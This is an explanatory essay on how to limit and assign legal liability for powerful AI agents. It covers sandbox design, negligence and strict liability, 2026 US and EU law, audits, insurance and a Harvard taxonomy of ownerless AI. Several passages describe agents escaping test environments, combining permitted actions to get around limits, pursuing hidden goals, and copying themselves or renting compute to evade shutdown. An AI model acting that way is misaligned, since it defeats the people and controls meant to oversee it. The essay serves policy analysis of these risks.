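A hospital keeps its morphine in a locked cupboard and may require two nurses to sign it out. It lets a surgeon read her own patients' records but not other patients', and it doesn't let her pay suppliers. These limits would hold against a surgeon ten times as clever, provided she couldn't find another way to get the morphine.

Companies can set similar limits for AI agents, but the usual ones rest on assumptions about people. A payment card with a $100 limit is fairly safe with one employee. If a company gives the same limit to 10,000 instances of an AI, together they can spend $1 million, so it has to cap the total as well. A two-key rule, which requires two people to approve an action, depends on each person judging the action separately. They may not do so if both read the same summary by the AI.

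Need-to-know access assumes that people can't work out what nobody has told them. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder. He got the idea by combining two sets of medical papers that didn't cite each other, without running any experiments, and a small trial later gave it some support. An AI that has read most of the published literature could fill much larger gaps in what its principal chose to show it.

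The strength of any such limit depends on whether its designer foresaw the routes around it. Suppose a test environment has fifty ways out, and the designer has a 1% chance of leaving each one open. An agent that would notice a tenth of the open routes has about a 5% chance of getting out, while one that would notice all of them has about a 40% chance. If the designer cuts her chance of leaving each route open to 0.1%, the better agent's chance falls to about 5%. The agent's ability stops mattering only when every route is closed. Closing all fifty is enough only if there are no others, and the designer can't close a route she doesn't know about.

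She can reduce this problem by listing what the agent may do and blocking everything else, including actions nobody thought of. But the agent can still combine permitted actions into something she never meant to permit. For example, a surgeon without a key to the cupboard can still send a nurse to it by writing a prescription.

Several laboratories disclosed in 2026 that their agents had reached external systems during tests. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* says such agents escaped their developers' control.

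Tighter limits also make an agent less useful. As Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) points out, an agent needs credentials, accounts and sometimes payment details to do anything worthwhile, so its owner has a reason to keep granting it more access. A company could confine a superhuman agent to answering questions in text, but people would still act on its answers.

### Paying for carelessness or for harm

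When a limit fails, the victim can try to sue whoever built or used the agent. Under a negligence rule, the victim must show that the defendant took too little care. One common test compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent on average. Suppose a safeguard costs $2 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $500 million accident from 3% to 2%. It prevents an average of $5 million of harm a year, so a company that skipped it would be negligent under this test.

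Strict liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes, no matter how careful it was. Even with the safeguard, the agent in the example does $10 million of harm a year on average. If the agent earns the company $8 million a year after the cost of the safeguard, a negligence rule lets the company keep that money and leaves the victims uncompensated. Under strict liability, the company would lose $2 million a year, so it would have to find a better safeguard or stop using the agent.

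A court applying a negligence rule has to decide what a careful developer would have done. With a superhuman system, even the developer may not know, and if nobody could have foreseen what the agent did, failing to prevent it wasn't careless. Negligence therefore works badly against dangers that people are unaware of. Under strict liability, the court needs to establish only that the company's AI caused the harm, so the developer has a reason to look for dangers that nobody has listed.

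Under strict liability, however, a company that pays for all of the harm but collects only part of the benefit may withhold a system that would do more good than harm, such as a cheap medical adviser for people who can't see a doctor.

### The law at the end of 2026

American law mostly treats an AI agent as a tool. Dickinson Wright explains that under the Restatement (Third) of Agency a computer program is an instrument of the person using it, so a company can't defend itself by saying that its agent acted on its own. A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline argued that its website's chatbot was responsible for its own wrong answer, but the tribunal held the airline liable.

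California has put this principle into a statute. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The statute, as published in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, still lets defendants dispute causation and foreseeability, or show that someone else was at fault. It therefore removes one defense without creating strict liability. A California Legislature analysis of the bill restates the general rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care or skill".

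Hacking laws are harder to apply because they generally require the defendant to have acted intentionally or knowingly, and a company may not have known what its agent was doing. On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act to deal with this. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would cover operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. It would also make developers criminally and civilly liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and didn't adopt reasonable safeguards.

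Hawley has said that the principle "if you break it, you pay for it" should apply to AI companies, as MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports. His bill is narrower, since it would not hold a developer with reasonable safeguards liable.

The bill is not law. On 18 November, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) still listed it among proposals the next Congress might consider. If the present Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will have majorities in both houses of the next Congress, but President Trump has repeatedly rejected new rules on AI.

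The European Union relies more on fines. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers must, among other things, document their models, and those with the most powerful models must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. The Commission can fine a company for neglecting these duties even if nobody has been hurt. A separate directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, extends strict liability for defective products to software, though the victim must still show that the product was defective.

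### What an auditor can check

Regulators can fine a company for neglecting its duties only if they find out about the neglect. Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of the largest AI developers, under a 2026 law, SB 315. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the law as a move from asking companies to describe their precautions to asking for proof that the precautions work.

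The annual audits start in January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor must have technical expertise in AI safety and must examine the developer's compliance with the law and its internal controls. Wilson Sonsini notes that the developer must provide all reasonably necessary material, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer must publish a summary within 30 days of receiving the report.

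However, the developer still hires the auditor, who may hope to be hired again. Esther Duflo and colleagues published an experiment on this problem in 2013, using factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Auditors whom the factories had chosen and paid reported that 7% of the factories exceeded a limit on air pollution, while independent checks put the share at 59%. When the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings, the auditors reported far more honestly and the factories polluted less. Illinois could adopt the same arrangement without any new knowledge about AI.

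Even an honest auditor also has a harder job with AI than with smoke, which a device can measure. Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* that METR's president told senators that people often can't supervise agents in detail. An auditor can confirm that a company ran the tests it promised, restricted access to its weights and acted on warnings, and these checks don't become much harder as the model improves. But a company could follow its safety plan perfectly and still release a dangerous model, because neither its staff nor the auditor understood the danger.

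### Harm larger than the company

Even a very rich company is judgment-proof for a large enough catastrophe, because it can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $500 billion has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the company's expected liability is only $50 million. It would refuse to pay $100 million a year for a safeguard that removed the risk entirely.

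The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts charge for such risks in advance, by awarding punitive damages when an AI causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. Suppose the company in the example has a 1% chance each year of such a near miss. An extra penalty of $95 billion per near miss would cost it $950 million a year on average. Together with the $50 million, this equals the full $1 billion, and the company could pay it.

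To set that penalty, a court would have to estimate how close the near miss came to catastrophe and how often such near misses become catastrophes. Experts' estimates could differ by a factor of a hundred. The penalty also gives a company a strong reason to hide near misses. American aviation, by contrast, usually spares pilots a penalty if they promptly report an unintentional mistake. A legislature could combine the two approaches by penalizing near misses but penalizing their concealment much more heavily. These penalties do nothing about an AI that behaves perfectly until it can do enormous harm, because there would be no near miss to penalize.

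Another reply is to make AI companies insure one another. Each large American nuclear reactor carries about $500 million of insurance, and if an accident costs more, the owners of all the reactors must contribute, up to a total of more than $15 billion. An AI company that might have to pay for a competitor's accident would have a reason to press that competitor to be careful.

An insurer selling ordinary compulsory cover has to estimate the risk as well as observe how careful its customers are. Fire insurers can base their estimates on centuries of records, but a new AI model has no such history. An insurer also relies on most of its customers not claiming at the same time, so if a thousand of them use the same model, one fault in it could bankrupt the insurer.

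Executives, unlike companies, can be imprisoned. Murphy says the bill would threaten the heads of big AI companies with prison, and Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI's Sam Altman personally as well as the company. The threat of prison is equally strong however large the harm is. But prosecutors would have to show that the executive knew of the danger or should have known, and in a company with thousands of staff and far more AI agents, he may not have known.

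A government may need to step in beforehand to prevent harms that nobody could pay for. The draft law that Anthropic circulated in October would let the US government, with a judge's approval, block a model's release or use if there were an imminent risk of it killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion in damage. Officials would also have to recognise the risk in time, which is harder than adding up the damage afterwards.

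### Acts the owner could not have prevented

Arbel and colleagues would hold owners responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented, but expect many cases in which owners couldn't have prevented it. The law faced this problem long ago with employees. Under vicarious liability, if a delivery driver carelessly hits a cyclist, his employer pays, even if it chose him well, trained him and had no manager nearby.

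The employer couldn't have prevented that accident, but it decided how many vans to send out, how tight to make the schedule and whether to keep a driver with two previous crashes. It also profits from the deliveries. Similarly, a company that can't foresee what its AI agents will do can still decide how many to run, what they can access and whether the work is worth the risk. If it would lose money by paying for all the damage its agents do, it probably shouldn't use them.

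An employer usually isn't liable when an employee acts entirely for his own purposes, such as by using the company van to rob a bank. How to apply that exception to AI is unclear. An agent that breaks into another company's computers to finish its assignment is in a sense serving its owner, but one pursuing a hidden goal of its own might not be. Treating the AI as a tool avoids the question, since a tool has no purposes of its own.

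Vicarious liability has always operated alongside risks that the employee faces personally. An employee who drives for work can lose his licence, go to prison or get hurt in a crash, so he has his own reasons to drive carefully. An AI agent may have none, and the pressure to prevent harm then falls entirely on the company, which can respond only by changing or withdrawing the agent. If the company has no idea how much harm to expect, it may also underestimate the risk until the first large claim arrives.

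Another question is which company should pay. The developer is usually the only one that can retrain the model, while the business using the model decides what it can access. Dickinson Wright reports that one large AI provider's contracts now make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a term doesn't normally stop an injured outsider from suing the provider, but it can move costs onto businesses that can't correct the model.

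The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would shift the cost back to developers by making them strictly liable for some harms and voiding contract terms that unreasonably limit their liability, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*. A business using the AI could leave the case if the developer was solvent and within the court's reach. A draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March 2026 would let victims collect the whole sum from either the developer or the business if both had contributed to the harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). Both proposals would reduce the chance that the only defendant left is one that can't pay.

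### Dogs, foxes and wolves

None of this helps if an AI has no identifiable owner. Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, who work at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, look for an answer in medieval English law on animals. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes how they sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether somebody can answer for them:

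| | Somebody is accountable | Nobody is accountable |
|---|---|---|
| **Low risk** | Pomeranian: a city's chatbot that gives businesses wrong legal advice | Fox: an open model that thousands of developers copy and modify |
| **High risk** | Pit bull: a system that ranks emergency patients or drives a car | Wolf: a network of agents that earn money and create more agents, beyond anyone's control |

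The Harvard group compares AI systems to animals, sorting them by how dangerous they are and whether they have an owner. The owner of a relatively safe AI, like the owner of a Pomeranian, would pay for its mistakes. The owner of a more dangerous one, like the owner of a pit bull, would also face closer regulation. People would mostly tolerate ownerless AI that poses little danger, as they do foxes, although a developer who deliberately released a malicious model could still be liable. Dangerous, ownerless AI is like the wolves that medieval England tried to exterminate. The group doesn't necessarily call for eliminating such AI, but it wants regulators to keep it away from anything it could harm.

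The comparison with dogs is useful because the owner's liability never depended on the dog understanding the law. It also suggests a way to deal with foreseeability. The common law came to hold owners liable mainly if they already knew their dog was dangerous, which Americans call the one-bite rule. Similarly, harm caused by one instance of a model puts its developer on notice about every copy. But each new version in effect has no history, and a very capable one could do irreparable damage the first time it causes harm.

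Weinstock proposes that dangerous AI systems carry digital "dog tags" that identify their owner, permissions and capabilities. As with A-corps, the tags restore thin identity only if businesses check them. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act on 21 July 2026. Crowell & Moring describe the bill as letting verified agents use major online platforms, which would give owners a reason to identify their agents. An agent that steals a verified agent's credentials could still use those platforms.

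Weinstock suggests treating agents that nobody can trace to a person somewhat like corporations and prosecuting them directly, as prosecutors could do with an A-corp. That requires the agent to have assets a court can find and a reason to care about losing them. He also mentions government compensation funds and insurance pools paid for by the industry. These would help victims, but they wouldn't deter anyone unless each company's contribution depended on how safely it behaved.

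England's wolves died out because people killed them faster than they could breed. An AI that controlled its own weights could copy itself much faster than wolves breed, and an investigator would have to find every copy. The AI would still need computers, so a cloud provider that checked who was renting its machines could shut out an ownerless AI without understanding its plans, unless the AI found someone to rent them on its behalf.
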